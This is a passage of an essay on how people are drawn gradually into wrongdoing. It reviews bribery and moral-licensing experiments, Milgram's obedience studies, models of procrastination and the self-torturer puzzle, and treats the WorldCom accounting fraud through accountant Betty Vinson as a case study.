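Jacobs reports in *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First* that the odds of a student offering the severe bribe, a vacation, were 4.82 times higher when it was available at once than when it came after the mild bribe, a banquet. If 20% of students had reached the vacation by way of the banquet, odds 4.82 times higher would mean 55% offering it outright. Three more experiments gave similar results. The Association for Psychological Science's *When a ‘Golden Opportunity’ to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up* describes one in which players earned real money and another in which real people played every role. Participants consistently rated the severe bribe as less moral than the mild one.

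Part of this difference may arise because a student had to choose bribery twice to reach the vacation gradually. Suppose that 60% would choose it at any one decision, regardless of what they had done before. Then 60% would offer the vacation outright, but only 36% (0.6 × 0.6) would offer a banquet and then the vacation. The odds would be about 2.7 times as high for the outright offer, even though the banquet had changed nobody's willingness to bribe. The vacation was also worth less to a student who had already paid for a banquet and gained part of the advantage.

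Outside the laboratory, a recruiter who starts with small wrongs faces two problems. Each extra step gives the helper another chance to refuse, and a helper who has already gained something may not want to risk more. Building up to a large wrong therefore works as well as asking for it outright only if the small steps make people considerably more willing.

Köbis and colleagues suggest that one severe act is easier to justify than two acts in a row, because every corrupt act threatens a person's view of themselves as good. People can dismiss one bribe as an exception more easily than two. If so, the April form would make the clerk more reluctant in June.

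Many players in the bribery game may have been willing to offer the severe bribe from the start, which limits what the game can show about entrapment. Gradual steps would have had more room to increase bribery if few players had chosen the vacation outright, just as few people might agree outright to sign a false bank document. A researcher writing in The Conversation adds that the steep option, a banquet and a foreign trip, could pass for ordinary corporate hospitality, and that students haven't learned the practices of real workplaces.

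### Doing good after doing wrong

A person who has done something wrong may also try to make up for it. In a 1969 experiment by Carlsmith and Gross, people who believed they had given someone painful electric shocks were more likely than others to volunteer for an environmental campaign afterwards. This moral compensation did not help the person who seemed to be in pain or anyone else who might receive a shock.

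In 2024 Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, combined 132 comparisons of this kind, with 14,443 participants. They included only experiments that assigned people at random and had a neutral comparison group. They also combined 217 comparisons in which the first act was a good one. The main results were:

| First act | What experimenters measured next | Comparisons | Average effect (*g*) |
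|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong | Another wrong | 18 | 0.02 towards more wrongs |
| A wrong | A good deed | 113 | 0.27 towards more good deeds |
| A good deed | A wrong | 67 | 0.25 towards more wrongs |
| A good deed, without staged requests | Another good deed | 109 | 0.03 towards fewer good deeds |
| Agreeing to a small request for help | Agreeing to a larger one | 37 | 0.44 towards agreeing |

On average, then, committing one wrong didn't lead people to commit more. It didn't make them more careful either, which had seemed a possible result of the clerk's first falsification. This average is imprecise because it comes from only about 1,400 people. The 95% interval runs from 0.28 toward more wrongs to 0.24 toward fewer, so one wrong could easily make later ones slightly more likely.

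Ferguson and colleagues also estimate that the true effect varies widely between experiments, with a standard deviation of about 0.44. If the effects follow a bell curve, about a third of such situations would have a slope of at least 0.2, and nearly as many would have an effect at least that large in the opposite direction. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 18 comparisons, but it fits a literature in which some experimenters find a slope and others don't.

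There is more evidence for compensation, but it may overstate the effect because some unpublished experiments are probably missing. Ferguson and colleagues tried two statistical corrections, one of which reduced the estimated effect from 0.27 to 0.12 and the other to about zero. The researchers warn that both methods can overcorrect when samples are small and results vary widely, so they treat 0.27 as an upper estimate.

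Many of the first "wrongs" were also rather mild. In 43 of the 132 comparisons, people only failed to do something good, as when Cialdini's participants declined two years of unpaid counselling before agreeing to the zoo trip. In 48 comparisons, people only remembered or imagined a wrong. The result doesn't depend on the refusals, however, since the average was still 0.25 in the 64 comparisons where people actively did something wrong, or recalled or imagined doing so.

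Compensating for a wrong by doing good elsewhere does little to protect the people harmed, because the wrongdoer can still continue. The clerk could volunteer at a food bank in May and still alter the figure in June. Volunteering might even help the clerk keep feeling like a decent person, though these experiments rarely follow anyone past the second act.

How people think about the first wrong may affect what they do next. Ferguson and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Cornelissen and others in which people recalled something unethical they had done. Those who thought about it in terms of abstract moral values then shared less money with a stranger, and cheated more, than people who had recalled something neutral. Those who thought about its immediate consequences shared more and cheated less. Perhaps thinking about the person they hurt makes people want to put things right. If so,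 the clerk is less likely to want to, because the backdated form seems to have hurt nobody.

People who have done a good deed seem slightly more willing to do wrong afterwards, as though the deed had earned them some leeway. This effect, called moral licensing, suggests that a recruiter might do better to ask first for a good deed than for a small wrong. But two corrections for missing studies each reduce the estimated effect from 0.25 to about zero. When many laboratories repeated a well-known licensing experiment with 3,286 people, they found an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.87 in the original.

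The largest effect in the table, 0.44, is for charitable foot-in-the-door experiments. It is bigger than the small effects that many earlier meta-analyses of the technique report, and Ferguson and colleagues knew of no large replication of these experiments. Still, good deeds led to more good deeds only when someone made a small request and then a larger one. Without that sequence, the average effect over 109 comparisons was close to zero.

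Self-perception doesn't explain this pattern well. It implies that a real act should affect people more than an imagined one, and should have the most effect on similar later acts. Ferguson and colleagues found neither difference after accounting for other features of the experiments. The effect of staged requests may depend on the person asking, on the growing size of the requests, or on the fact that both requests are for help.

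### When a slope is more likely

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experimenters tested different sequences. Garrett's participants repeated one act dozens of times. Ferguson and colleagues combined experiments in which participants acted once and then made one later choice. When the first act was a wrong, that choice was usually whether to do a good deed. *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?* defines the moral slippery slope as a tendency to "repeat and escalate" unethical behaviour, but repeating and escalating are separate tendencies. Someone who backdates a form every month repeats a wrong but may never commit a worse one.

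A simple calculation shows how getting used to lying could make lies grow when the reward stays the same. Suppose that a lie of *m* pounds brings a benefit of 10*m* and a discomfort of *m*². Lying then pays until an extra pound adds more discomfort than benefit, which happens at £5. If every lie reduces the discomfort of the next by 10%, the discomfort after *n* lies is 0.9ⁿ × *m*², and the most attractive lie is

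*m* = 5 / 0.9ⁿ

This is £5.56 after one lie and about £14 after ten. Nobody has to ask for the bigger lies, because the liar chooses them.

Köbis and colleagues' explanation amounts to adding a fixed difficulty to every corrupt act, whatever its size. People face it once for a vacation alone and twice for a banquet followed by a vacation. If they get used to it at the same rate, the second act is only 10% easier, so the gradual route is 1.9 times as hard as the direct one. The jar task may have avoided most of this difficulty, since a wrong guess about some pennies hardly feels like a separate act of corruption. On this account, small steps work best when each is too minor to count as an act that needs justifying.

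Garrett's participants lied every few seconds and their lies still grew, so speed doesn't account for the difference, although Köbis has suggested that people may be especially reluctant to commit several corrupt acts in rapid succession. Garrett's participants could also make each lie only slightly bigger than the last, while the players in the bribery game went straight from a banquet to a vacation.

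The clerk's year has features of both experiments. Backdating the tenth form should be easier than backdating the first, and each form could be a little more misleading than the one before. Signing the annual account is a different act, so the clerk may feel its full discomfort no matter how many forms came earlier. A manager who wanted to exploit the clerk's habit would try to present the signature as just another form.

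The clerk is also responding to another person's requests, unlike participants in the jar task or the bribery game. In the foot-in-the-door experiments, someone did make requests, but they were for good deeds. Dolinski and Grzyb's one-shock test is closer to the clerk's case, and it provided no good evidence that the steps mattered.

Someone who keeps asking can also succeed without changing the other person. The researcher writing in The Conversation had interviewed a corrupt politician who gave in after a briber's months of grooming, and points out that no experiment can reproduce that kind of pressure. Suppose that a politician has a 5% chance of accepting a bribe on any given day, because of debts or a bad mood, and that this chance never changes. A briber who asks on 20 different days has a 64% chance of success (1 − 0.95²⁰), even though the politician has become no more corruptible.

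## Why each step makes the whole harder to admit

A helper can see that the whole course is wrong and still take the next step. In *Obedience to Authority* (1974), Milgram explains that a participant who breaks off would have to tell himself, "Everything I have done to this point is bad." Going on to the end spares him that admission and makes the earlier shocks look more reasonable. Going on is also easier because the experimenter never asks him to begin anything new. Staw proposed much the same motive for the business students who kept funding a failing product line, but they had only a poor decision to defend, while Milgram's participants believed they had hurt someone.

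In *Destroying the innocent with a clear conscience*, a chapter on the Holocaust, Sabini and Silver (1980) argue that each step commits a person to a judgment of the one before. If Gilbert's teacher condemns the 165-volt shock but can't say what makes it worse than the 150, he has to condemn the 150 as well, then the 135 for the same reason, and so on down to the first switch.

This suggests another reason people tended to stop when the learner protested. They could refuse then without condemning themselves, because the learner had not objected to the earlier shocks. The clerk gets a similar chance in December. After months of altering ledgers, the clerk can still say "I've never put my name to anything the bank will read", and refuse on that ground without mentioning the ledgers.

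Milgram inferred from watching participants that they continued to give shocks to defend the ones they had already given, but the experiments support this only weakly. When Dolinski and Grzyb asked participants to start at 150 volts, they found no good evidence that people with no earlier shocks to defend were more likely to refuse. Most participants who received orders by telephone stopped before the end, although they had as much to defend as those who received them in person.

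Milgram's description of the people who broke off also fits his explanation a little awkwardly. He says that nearly all their tension vanished once they had disobeyed, and that they were left mainly with a sense of having deserted the experimenter, whom they had promised to help. So admitting to the earlier shocks may be less painful than people expect, although those who broke off may have been the ones who found the admission easiest.

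### How the past outgrows the next step

A small model, meant only as an illustration, shows how the pressure could build. Suppose the wrong done at step *i* has size *i*, so the first has size 1, the second has size 2 and so on. After *n* steps the next wrong has size *n* + 1, but stopping means owning up to

1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2

If the first wrong has size 1 and each later one is larger by 1, then after one step the past wrongs total 1 and the next has size 2, so the comparison favours stopping. The two are equal after the second step, and from the third step on the past total is larger. After ten steps, the past wrongs total 55 and the next has size 11. A helper who thinks that going on will put off the admission may therefore see the next step as the lesser evil.

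Much depends on how fast the wrongs grow:

| How the wrongs grow | Next wrong after ten steps | Total of past wrongs | Past divided by next |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same size | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| By 1 each time | 11 | 55 | 5 |
| By half each time | 57.7 | 113.3 | 2.0 |
| Doubling each time | 1,024 | 1,023 | 1.0 |

If each wrong is twice as bad as the last, all the past wrongs together are never as bad as the next one. So a recruiter who relies on people's reluctance to admit what they have already done has to keep the increases small, even if nobody would notice a big one.

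The model predicts that stopping is easiest at the start, so some of Milgram's men should have stopped early, but in the 1963 experiment nobody did so before 300 volts. They may have seen nothing wrong with the weak shocks, in which case they would have felt they had nothing to admit until the learner pounded on the wall. Most of those who refused did so soon afterwards, which fits the model, but the same pattern would appear if the men most inclined to refuse simply dropped out first.

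Guilt about the past can also push a person towards confession. Suppose it makes each month of silence as painful as a fraction *h* of a full confession. Someone who expects to keep quiet for *m* months then suffers *h* × *m* × 55 by staying silent and 55 by confessing now, so confession is easier whenever *h* × *m* is greater than 1. In this version, having more to confess makes both options worse in the same proportion, so it doesn't affect which one the person chooses.

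The choice depends instead on how well the person can put the past out of mind. A clerk who thinks about the forms only when one lands on the desk might have an *h* of 0.01, and could keep quiet for about eight years before confession became easier. A clerk who lies awake over them, with an *h* of 0.25, would find confession easier if the silence had to last more than four months. Some people may do good elsewhere instead of confessing, which could lower *h* but would leave the records false.

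The model also predicts confession when the truth is likely to come out anyway, by the same arithmetic as for the clerk's legal penalty. After ten steps, stopping is easier if the chance of having to face the whole regardless is above five in six (55 out of 66). After one step, the chance only has to be above one in three. But people can sometimes escape the need to admit something to themselves by not thinking about it, whereas the clerk can't escape a court that way.

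### Putting off the refusal

Someone can also keep going without ever deciding to. Akerlof (1991) begins *Procrastination and Obedience* with an episode from his own life. According to The New Yorker, he meant to post a box of clothes to his friend Joseph Stiglitz in the United States, but for more than eight months he woke up each day and decided that "the next morning would be the day". He finally added the clothes to another friend's shipment, not long before he went home himself.

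The explanation needs two assumptions. One is that immediate costs stand out more than later ones, by what *Time-inconsistent Planning* (2019) calls a "salience factor". The other is that the person doesn't foresee that tomorrow's choice will look just like today's. Let posting the box take effort *c*, let each day's delay cost *x*, and let today's effort feel larger than it is by a fraction *δ*. Posting today then feels like (1 + *δ*)*c* and posting tomorrow feels like *c* + *x*, so he waits whenever

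*δc* > *x*

Suppose, for illustration, that *c* is 50, *x* is 1 and *δ* is 0.1. Posting the box today feels like 55 and posting it tomorrow feels like 51, so he waits. The next morning he faces the same figures. After 240 days he has lost 240 by waiting, nearly five times the effort he was avoiding, although he never lost more than 1 from a single day's decision. Akerlof uses this kind of near-rational choice to explain drug abuse, low savings, membership of cults and gangs, and undue obedience.

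On his account, Milgram's participants put off refusing in the same way, always to the next switch. This fits quite well with Milgram's own report that many participants decided they should give no more shocks but couldn't act on that decision. One told the experimenter, "I'm not going to kill that man in there," and went on obeying.

*Procrastination with variable present bias* (2016) describes the waste in Akerlof's example of a delayed box of clothes as linear, so doubling the delay roughly doubles the loss. When each wrong is larger than the last, the total harm rises roughly with the square of the number of steps. Delay should therefore become harder to justify as it goes on.

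Suppose refusing causes the clerk 50 units of awkwardness and *δ* is 0.2. Refusing now feels like 60, while refusing after one more falsification feels like 50 plus the size of that falsification. The clerk goes along as long as the next falsification is smaller than 10 and refuses by the eleventh request at the latest, so procrastination alone would not lead the clerk very far.

It can carry the clerk much further if Milgram's remark is right. If refusing also means owning up to everything so far, it costs 50 + *n*(*n* + 1)/2, and the clerk puts it off whenever

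0.2 × (50 + *n*(*n* + 1)/2) > *n* + 1

This is true for every *n*. After ten steps, refusing now feels like 126 and refusing after the eleventh feels like 116, so the clerk always intends to refuse next time and never does. With *δ* at 0.1, however, the clerk would refuse the eighth request, so the pattern continues only if the clerk gives immediate awkwardness enough weight. It also requires that the clerk not learn from experience. A clerk who noticed that six plans to refuse had already failed would have to compare refusing now with perhaps never refusing.

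Economists can explain some of Akerlof's examples without assuming that anyone made a mistake. A man who doesn't post a box may not think it worth the trouble, and a participant who doesn't defy the experimenter may not much mind giving the shocks. This explanation is less plausible for the men who trembled and begged to stop than for a clerk who never meets anyone from the bank.

### Steps that each look worth taking

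Akerlof's procrastinator makes a small mistake every day. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes someone who seems to make no mistake at any step and still ends up worse off than at the start.

*Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* (Voorhoeve and Binmore, 2005) describes Alice, who wears a portable device that continuously passes an electric current through her body. Its dial runs from 0 to 1,000, and she may try any setting before the deal begins. She can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but 1,000 is excruciating. Each week after that, she may turn the dial up one notch and receive $10,000, but she can never turn it back.

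Every week Alice can have another $10,000 for no extra pain that she can notice, so it seems reasonable to turn the dial. After 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, she has $10 million and would give it all back to return to 0. Philosophers call her preferences intransitive, because she prefers each setting to the one below it but prefers the lowest to the highest. Quinn's remedy is for Alice to choose a sensible stopping point beforehand and keep to it, although one more turn will look better when she gets there.

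If Quinn is right, a person could be led into disaster without false beliefs, embarrassment or a past to defend. Alice has even tried the highest setting before she begins.

Voorhoeve and Binmore reply that the case as Quinn describes it is impossible. If 0 feels the same as 1, 1 the same as 2, and so on to the top, then 1,000 must feel the same as 0, but it doesn't. At least one turn must therefore make a difference, even if it only slightly raises the chance of discomfort at any given moment. For example, Alice might feel slight discomfort 18% of the time at setting 10 and 19% at setting 11.

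Quinn's defenders can accept this but say that each turn adds too little pain to outweigh $10,000. Voorhoeve and Binmore answer that Alice is then using a shortcut that people often use when options differ in two ways, which is to ignore the respect in which the options are similar and decide on the other. Because the pain is similar at neighbouring settings, Alice decides on the money a thousand times and never counts the pain. In experiments, the psychologist Amos Tversky got people to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A in this way, by giving them options that differed slightly in an important respect and plainly in a less important one. Voorhoeve and Binmore think that a rational person who sees where the shortcut leads will revise some of these choices.

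The shortcut also describes the clerk's behavior rather well. October's request is about as wrong as September's, but refusing it would mean a quarrel with the manager, so the clerk decides based on the quarrel. The clerk would give the wrongness far more weight if comparing April with December, but ignores it in the comparisons they actually make.

Not everyone accepts that Alice is irrational. *Intransitive Preferences, Vagueness, and the Structure of Procrastination* (2010) argues that people can have and act on intransitive preferences without being irrational. This dispute doesn't affect the clerk's case, because the bank loses its money whether or not the clerk was rational.

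Alice also has a better excuse than the clerk for not knowing where to stop. Her first ten turns are worth taking, since they earn her $100,000 for pain she barely notices, and no setting is obviously the last sensible one. The clerk had no reason to falsify anything. But wanting to be honest gives little protection against any one small request. It resembles what Tenenbaum and Raffman, in another reply to Quinn, call a "vague project", one that a person doesn't complete at any definite moment. Neither the first backdated form nor the next one obviously ruins a career of honest bookkeeping.

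### What the helper knows and avoids knowing

People find it easier to live with the harm they contribute to if they never consider it as a whole. Milgram saw participants narrow their attention to the mechanics of the task. Some turned their heads to avoid seeing the learner, and others read the word pairs so loudly that they drowned out his protests. Similarly, the clerk can concentrate on getting two columns to agree, which takes skill and has a right answer.

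This narrowing can happen without any wish to hide from the truth. Voorhoeve and Binmore cite Kahneman and Tversky's observation that people are better at judging changes than absolute amounts. "Is this worse than last month?" is easier to answer than "How bad is all of it together?", so a tired person with a clear conscience may ask only the first question.

The words people use for a step can also hide the total. The manager asks the clerk to "tidy up" the ledger or make an "adjustment", which honest clerks do every day. Milgram thought that people let an authority define the meaning of what they are doing. In his experiment, the experimenter described giving 400 volts to a man who had stopped answering as "continuing". A euphemism works best when it is partly true, because a clerk who objects to an "adjustment" then seems to be accusing the manager of wrongdoing.

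The clerk can also avoid asking. Akerlof argues that people filter out information that counts against the course they are on, which strengthens a commitment that was already too strong. He therefore recommends a constant supply of contradictory information. A clerk who works alone with the manager has no such supply. Regular lunches with an auditor could provide one, though perhaps more than the clerk is comfortable with.

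Whether this is ignorance, avoidance or self-deception depends on how the helper would respond to the truth. An ignorant helper has had no warning and would accept the truth if told. An avoider suspects something and takes steps not to find out. A self-deceiver already has the evidence but believes something more comfortable. Avoidance requires some knowledge, because a person can't reliably avoid learning a fact without knowing roughly where they would learn it.

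Conduct can sometimes reveal whether someone is ignorant of a problem or unwilling to admit it. Milgram describes participants who said that the shocks didn't hurt but refused to try a stronger one themselves. A similar test for the clerk would be to invite them to lend the firm their own savings on the basis of the accounts. A clerk who calls the figures "basically right" but turns pale at that offer was not ignorant. The clerk would probably pass this test in April but fail it by December.

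Milgram thought that few obedient participants denied what was happening, and that far more denied responsibility for it. At 375 volts, one man said he was worried that something had happened to the learner and asked whether the experimenter accepted all responsibility. The experimenter said he did, and the man continued to 450 volts. He had just described the danger, so he can hardly have been hiding it from himself.

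Other participants in Milgram's obedience experiments made small gestures of mercy. Some pressed the shock switch for only a tenth of the usual time of about half a second, and some stressed the right answer as they read out the choices. Milgram thought these gestures mainly helped people keep seeing themselves as kind. A clerk who persuades the manager to overstate stock by 15% instead of 20% may likewise feel that the day's work was honest on balance.

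Paperwork makes it especially easy to look only at the immediate step. According to a psychology textbook published by Macmillan, Nazi leaders expected most German civil servants to resist shooting or gassing Jews themselves, but found them surprisingly willing to handle the paperwork of the Holocaust. This doesn't show how much each official knew, but it suggests that someone who would recoil from an act may still process a form that makes it possible.

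### Responsibility for a whole reached by steps

The clerk is arguably no less to blame for a fraud reached by small steps than for one agreed to at once. A person led through ten steps has ten chances to refuse, rather than the single chance of someone who hears the whole plan. The clerk refused at none of them, even after the ledger showed clear signs of trouble.

Lepora and Goodin hold that not asking is no excuse either. Someone else's offer to take the responsibility doesn't help much. When the experimenter accepted all of it at 375 volts, the learner could blame him too, but could still blame the participant giving the shocks.

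There may be a practical reason to hold helpers responsible too. According to FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, Burger, Girgis and Manning (2011) found that a sense of personal responsibility was crucial to participants' decisions to resist. Concern for the learner could make people reluctant without making them stop. If a sense of responsibility leads people to refuse, a general belief that small steps excuse them would weaken it. This doesn't prove that helpers deserve to be held responsible, and participants who refused may have talked more about responsibility because they had refused.

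The best argument for leniency is that the clerk never chose the fraud as a whole. Ten slightly bad decisions reveal less about a person than one decision to do something terrible, even when the damage is the same. Someone who agreed in April to defraud the bank would have knowingly accepted the entire loss. The clerk accepted a late form, then a corrected figure, and before December never weighed the bank's loss against the wish to avoid trouble.

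The pressure may also have been stronger than the clerk could have known. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) argues that authority may influence people's decisions more than they realise and so erode their ethical autonomy, meaning their capacity to make their own moral choices. The Yale students who expected about one person in 100 to obey to the end had clearly underestimated this influence. People are less to blame for not preparing for pressure they didn't know about. But this excuse gets weaker each time, because a clerk who has given in to the manager four times has learned something about how hard it is to say no.

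A manager who planned the whole sequence deserves more blame than one who drifted into it. The clerk may be equally to blame in both cases, since blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided between them. But the clerk deserves less blame if they asked where the requests were leading and the manager lied to hide the plan, because asking is what a careful person would do.

The arguments for leniency mostly concern how the clerk came to face the December signature, and they apply much less to the decision to sign. By then the clerk can see the whole, and the main reason to sign is that telling the truth would now do the clerk serious harm. Judging by the model, that harm can be several times larger than the wrong immediately at hand, but signing shifts it to a bank that had no part in any of the steps. A clerk who first saw the whole in December and refused to sign would have to answer for a backdated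 form and an altered figure, but not for a fraud on the bank.

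## How organisations and recruiters lead people in by steps

The clerk's case closely resembles the real one of Betty Vinson, an accountant at the American telephone company WorldCom. Between October 2000 and April 2002, she and a colleague, Troy Normand, helped the company hide about $5 billion of costs. Nobody seems to have planned all of this in advance. Both accountants wanted to resign after the first large false entry.

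Much of the record comes from *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003), an inquiry by three directors who were new to WorldCom's board. They couldn't interview the executives in charge, and could question Vinson and Normand only about accounting procedures. Most of what we know about Vinson's reasons comes from her testimony and a 2003 profile in the magazine *CFO*, which relies on unnamed people close to those involved. She was awaiting sentence when the profile appeared, so anyone speaking for her had good reason to stress her reluctance.

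### WorldCom's seven false quarters

WorldCom's largest expense was its "line costs", the fees it paid to carry calls over other companies' networks. Investors watched these costs as a share of revenue. The company kept reporting a share of about 42%, although the true figure was typically above 50%.

WorldCom also kept reserves, sums set aside for expected bills. If the bills turn out smaller, an accountant can properly "release" the surplus, which lowers the costs reported for that quarter. According to Beresford and colleagues, WorldCom was already releasing reserves improperly in the second quarter of 1999, more than a year before the entries for which prosecutors charged Vinson.

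Vinson's part may have begun with a smaller entry. In the second quarter of 2000 the company's controller, David Myers, told David Schneeman, the acting finance chief of a subsidiary, to release $50 million. Schneeman asked why, got no explanation and refused, even after Myers threatened to fly to Washington and make the entry himself. Vinson then made the entry from head office.

In October 2000 her supervisor, Buford Yates, passed on a request more than 16 times as large. Myers and Scott Sullivan, WorldCom's finance chief, wanted to use $828 million of reserves to reduce line costs. Vinson and Normand told Yates that this wasn't good accounting, according to CFO. Yates said he was unhappy about it too, but that Myers had assured him it would never happen again. The two accountants made the transfer. The SEC (2002), which regulates American securities markets, later sued them over this entry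 and the six that followed:

| Quarter | Line costs hidden | Running total | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2000 | $828 million | $828 million | reserves |
| Q4 2000 | $407 million | $1,235 million | reserves |
| Q1 2001 | $771 million | $2,006 million | costs recorded as assets |
| Q2 2001 | $560 million | $2,566 million | the same |
| Q3 2001 | $743 million | $3,309 million | the same |
| Q4 2001 | $941 million | $4,250 million | the same |
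| Q1 2002 | $818 million | $5,068 million | the same |

Beresford and colleagues divide some of these sums differently. They found, for example, that only $544 million of the $771 million ended up among the assets, and that most of the rest came from yet another reserve.

The sums didn't rise steadily as Milgram's voltages did. The first was the second largest, and Vinson seems to have recognised at once that it was improper. So this was not a case of honest accountants moving gradually from trivial adjustments to billions, unless the earlier $50 million entry had prepared Vinson for the next one, and a single entry is weak evidence of that. In October 2000, she and Normand couldn't see how many more entries would follow.

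On 26 October, the day WorldCom published the false results, Vinson told Yates that she was planning to resign. Normand felt much the same. Several days later Sullivan met them both and compared the company to an aircraft carrier with planes in the air. He said they could leave only after the planes had landed. Normand said he was worried about being held liable. Sullivan answered that they had done nothing illegal, that he would take all responsibility, and that nobody would ask them to do it again. Milgram's experimenter gave a similar assurance to the man who had reached 375 volts.

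Sullivan's comparison is clever because it makes resigning look like the harmful act. It also sets no date for leaving, since a struggling company always has problems left to resolve. He broke his promise not to repeat the entry almost immediately, as the table shows.

Vinson's reasons for staying were mostly ordinary. She earned more than her husband, the family depended on her health insurance, and she was nervous about looking for work in middle age. WorldCom was among the best-paying employers in its part of Mississippi. She also told herself that if one of the country's most admired finance chiefs thought the transfer was all right, she was in no position to question it. She later testified, as the Las Vegas Sun reported, "I felt like if I didn't make the entries, I wouldn't be working there." None of these reasons depended on her having already made a false entry.

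By April 2001 WorldCom had used up most of its reserves, and Sullivan ordered a different method. A company can spread the cost of a cable over the years it will use it, but it has to count the fee for carrying last month's calls at once, because that fee buys nothing that lasts. WorldCom began recording such fees as though they had bought equipment. Sullivan testified that he had told the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, a month earlier that this "wasn't right", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Witness Says He Warned Ebbers* (2005).

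Vinson thought the new method was even less defensible than the old one. She felt that threatening to resign again would achieve nothing, so she started writing a résumé and went along with it. CFO magazine reports that she backdated the entries to February, but the SEC and the board's investigators both attribute the entries to a subordinate of Normand's.

The best evidence that the earlier steps changed anyone is the conduct of her superiors, Myers and Yates. In July 2000 a manager named Tony Minert suggested to them that the company treat the cost of its unused network as an asset. Yates replied that he and Myers had discussed the idea and could find no support for it in the accounting rules. Nine months later both men helped to carry it out. Few real cases come this close to the comparison needed to test for gradual entrapment, in which the same people reject a proposal before the earlier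 steps and accept it after them.

But other things had changed in those nine months. In July, Minert, a subordinate, suggested the idea while the company still had reserves to use. In April, the reserves were nearly gone, results were due within days, and the instruction came from Sullivan. Myers and Yates might have obeyed the same order in July.

### Why one false quarter required another

WorldCom's accounts also created a trap that had little to do with psychology. In early 2001 Sullivan and Myers told managers to bring line costs back to about 41% of revenue, the share the company had reported a year before. It had reached that share by releasing reserves, which it had since used up. Staff who worked on the plan told Beresford and colleagues that they had considered it pure fantasy.

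In the first quarter of 2001, true line costs were $4.88 billion, or about 50% of revenue, which puts revenue at roughly $9.8 billion. Reporting 42% meant hiding eight percentage points, or nearly $800 million. This did not reduce the next quarter's bills. If the accountants stopped hiding costs, the reported share would jump by eight points in three months and somebody would have to explain why.

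This would have put pressure even on an accountant hired that week, who had no past entries to defend. Myers later told an outside auditor that the practice had been wrong but was hard to stop once started. Sullivan saw a similar problem with one-off items that were inflating revenue. He warned Ebbers in a June 2001 voicemail that they were going to dig themselves into "a huge hole".

Vinson kept hoping that each transfer would be the last. She woke at night and lost weight. In early 2002 the company promoted her and raised her salary to about $80,000 a year. In late April, after the seventh entry, Normand did some sums and showed them to Yates. They realised that the company couldn't meet its projections without false entries for the rest of the year. They told Vinson, and all three agreed to make no more.

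This fits the explanation that people taking small steps don't see where they lead. The accountants had known for 18 months that the entries were wrong, and they refused when they saw how many were still to come. They may also have thought that discovery was getting closer, because the SEC had asked WorldCom for information in March.

Internal auditors confronted them in June, and a week later they told their story to federal officials in a hotel room. Vinson had hoped prosecutors would treat her as a witness, but her lawyer warned her that her choice of asset accounts interested them because it suggested she had done more than follow orders. At Ebbers's trial she said she had pulled some of her numbers "out of the air", according to Accounting Today's *WorldCom Accountants Take Stand in Ebbers Trial*. Vinson was sentenced to five months in prison and Ebbers to 25 years. Myers and Yates each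 got a year, and Sullivan got five, the Sun Journal reports.

### Who refused, and who did the work instead

Like Schneeman, Dolores DiCicco, who ran the finances of WorldCom's wireless division, refused repeated requests to cut her line costs by $150 million. Sullivan told her that she would eventually find the savings in disputed bills, and she replied that she would make the entry when she had found them. A manager at head office made the entry instead, though he later said he didn't remember doing so.

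The most gradual case is that of the WorldCom group that handled domestic line costs, which gave way twice before it refused. WorldCom's rule had been to keep money in reserve for 24 months in case a supplier sent a late bill. Under pressure to release more of this money, the group cut the period to 12 months in early 2000 and to 90 days at the end of the year. There was an argument for each change, since suppliers rarely billed so late, and the group told the auditors about both. Soon afterwards Myers or Yates asked for another $60 to $70 million. The official responsible, who had suggested the first change, refused because there would no longer be enough left to pay the bills.

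Most of these refusals protected the person who refused but didn't prevent the false entry, because head office could make it without them. The same thing happened with the last two entries in the table. By January 2002 nobody in the department that tracked equipment was comfortable making the entry, so one of its members drafted it and sent it to Vinson. In April Normand wouldn't ask his staff to make the entry, and the head of the equipment department also refused. After two weeks Vinson made it herself.

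Management's ability to ask someone else matters as much as any one employee's weakness. Suppose each of five accountants has only a 20% chance of agreeing to a false entry. A manager who can ask all five has a 67% chance of finding at least one who will agree (1 − 0.8⁵), even if none of them becomes more willing over time. A former colleague told CFO magazine that Vinson was known as someone who would "do anything you told her", so this kind of selection may explain why she was given so much of the work.

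Payment played a smaller part for the two accountants than for their superiors. In late 2000 Sullivan gave Myers, Yates and five other managers $20,000 each from his own money, half of it in a cheque to the manager's spouse. He asked for nothing in return. Beresford and colleagues do not list Vinson or Normand among the recipients. Yates also received a retention bonus that year, which a later court judgment counted among $263,809 of improper gains, according to the SEC. Vinson mainly got to keep her salary, which was still a strong incentive because she was her family's main earner.

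The accountants stayed mostly because they needed their jobs and because Sullivan persuaded them that the entries would end, and less because their past entries implicated them. Normand worried about liability within days of the first entry, but that made him want to leave. There is no sign that Sullivan threatened to expose anyone, and he could hardly have done so without exposing himself. Vinson almost left over the first $828 million, so she would very probably have refused if someone had asked her in October 2000 to falsify $5 billion over seven quarters. In that sense she was gradually entrapped, though more by repeating the entries than by making larger ones.

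### How wrongdoing becomes routine

*The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations* (Ashforth and Anand, 2003) describes three processes that make corruption seem normal. Institutionalisation turns a first corrupt act into part of an organisation's routine. Rationalisation provides beliefs that justify it. Socialisation leads newcomers to see corruption as permissible, or even desirable. According to the University of Arkansas' *Business As Usual*, Anand has said that in most cases the behaviour "creeps up on people" who never set out to be corrupt. This is a framework for describing cases, and WorldCom fits some parts of it much better than others.

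By the third quarter of 2001, staff in two other departments had come to expect the false entries, which they called "non-cash adjustments". Myers gave one of them the amount on a sticky note. The equipment department had recorded most of the first quarter's sum as ten imaginary assets of exactly $54.4 million each, with a tag that stood for "Scott Sullivan Prepaid Capacity". Another department produced two versions of its monthly spending report, one with the false entries and one without. None of these people had decided to commit fraud, but each regularly did a small task that the fraud depended on.

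Employees also rationalised the entries. Some assumed that Sullivan had found a loophole. Many who made them, including qualified accountants, said they saw their job as simply typing in numbers. *Business as usual*, a related paper that mentions WorldCom, argues that such rationalisations help explain how caring parents and pillars of the community could take part in frauds. Vinson, who taught Sunday school, fits that description.

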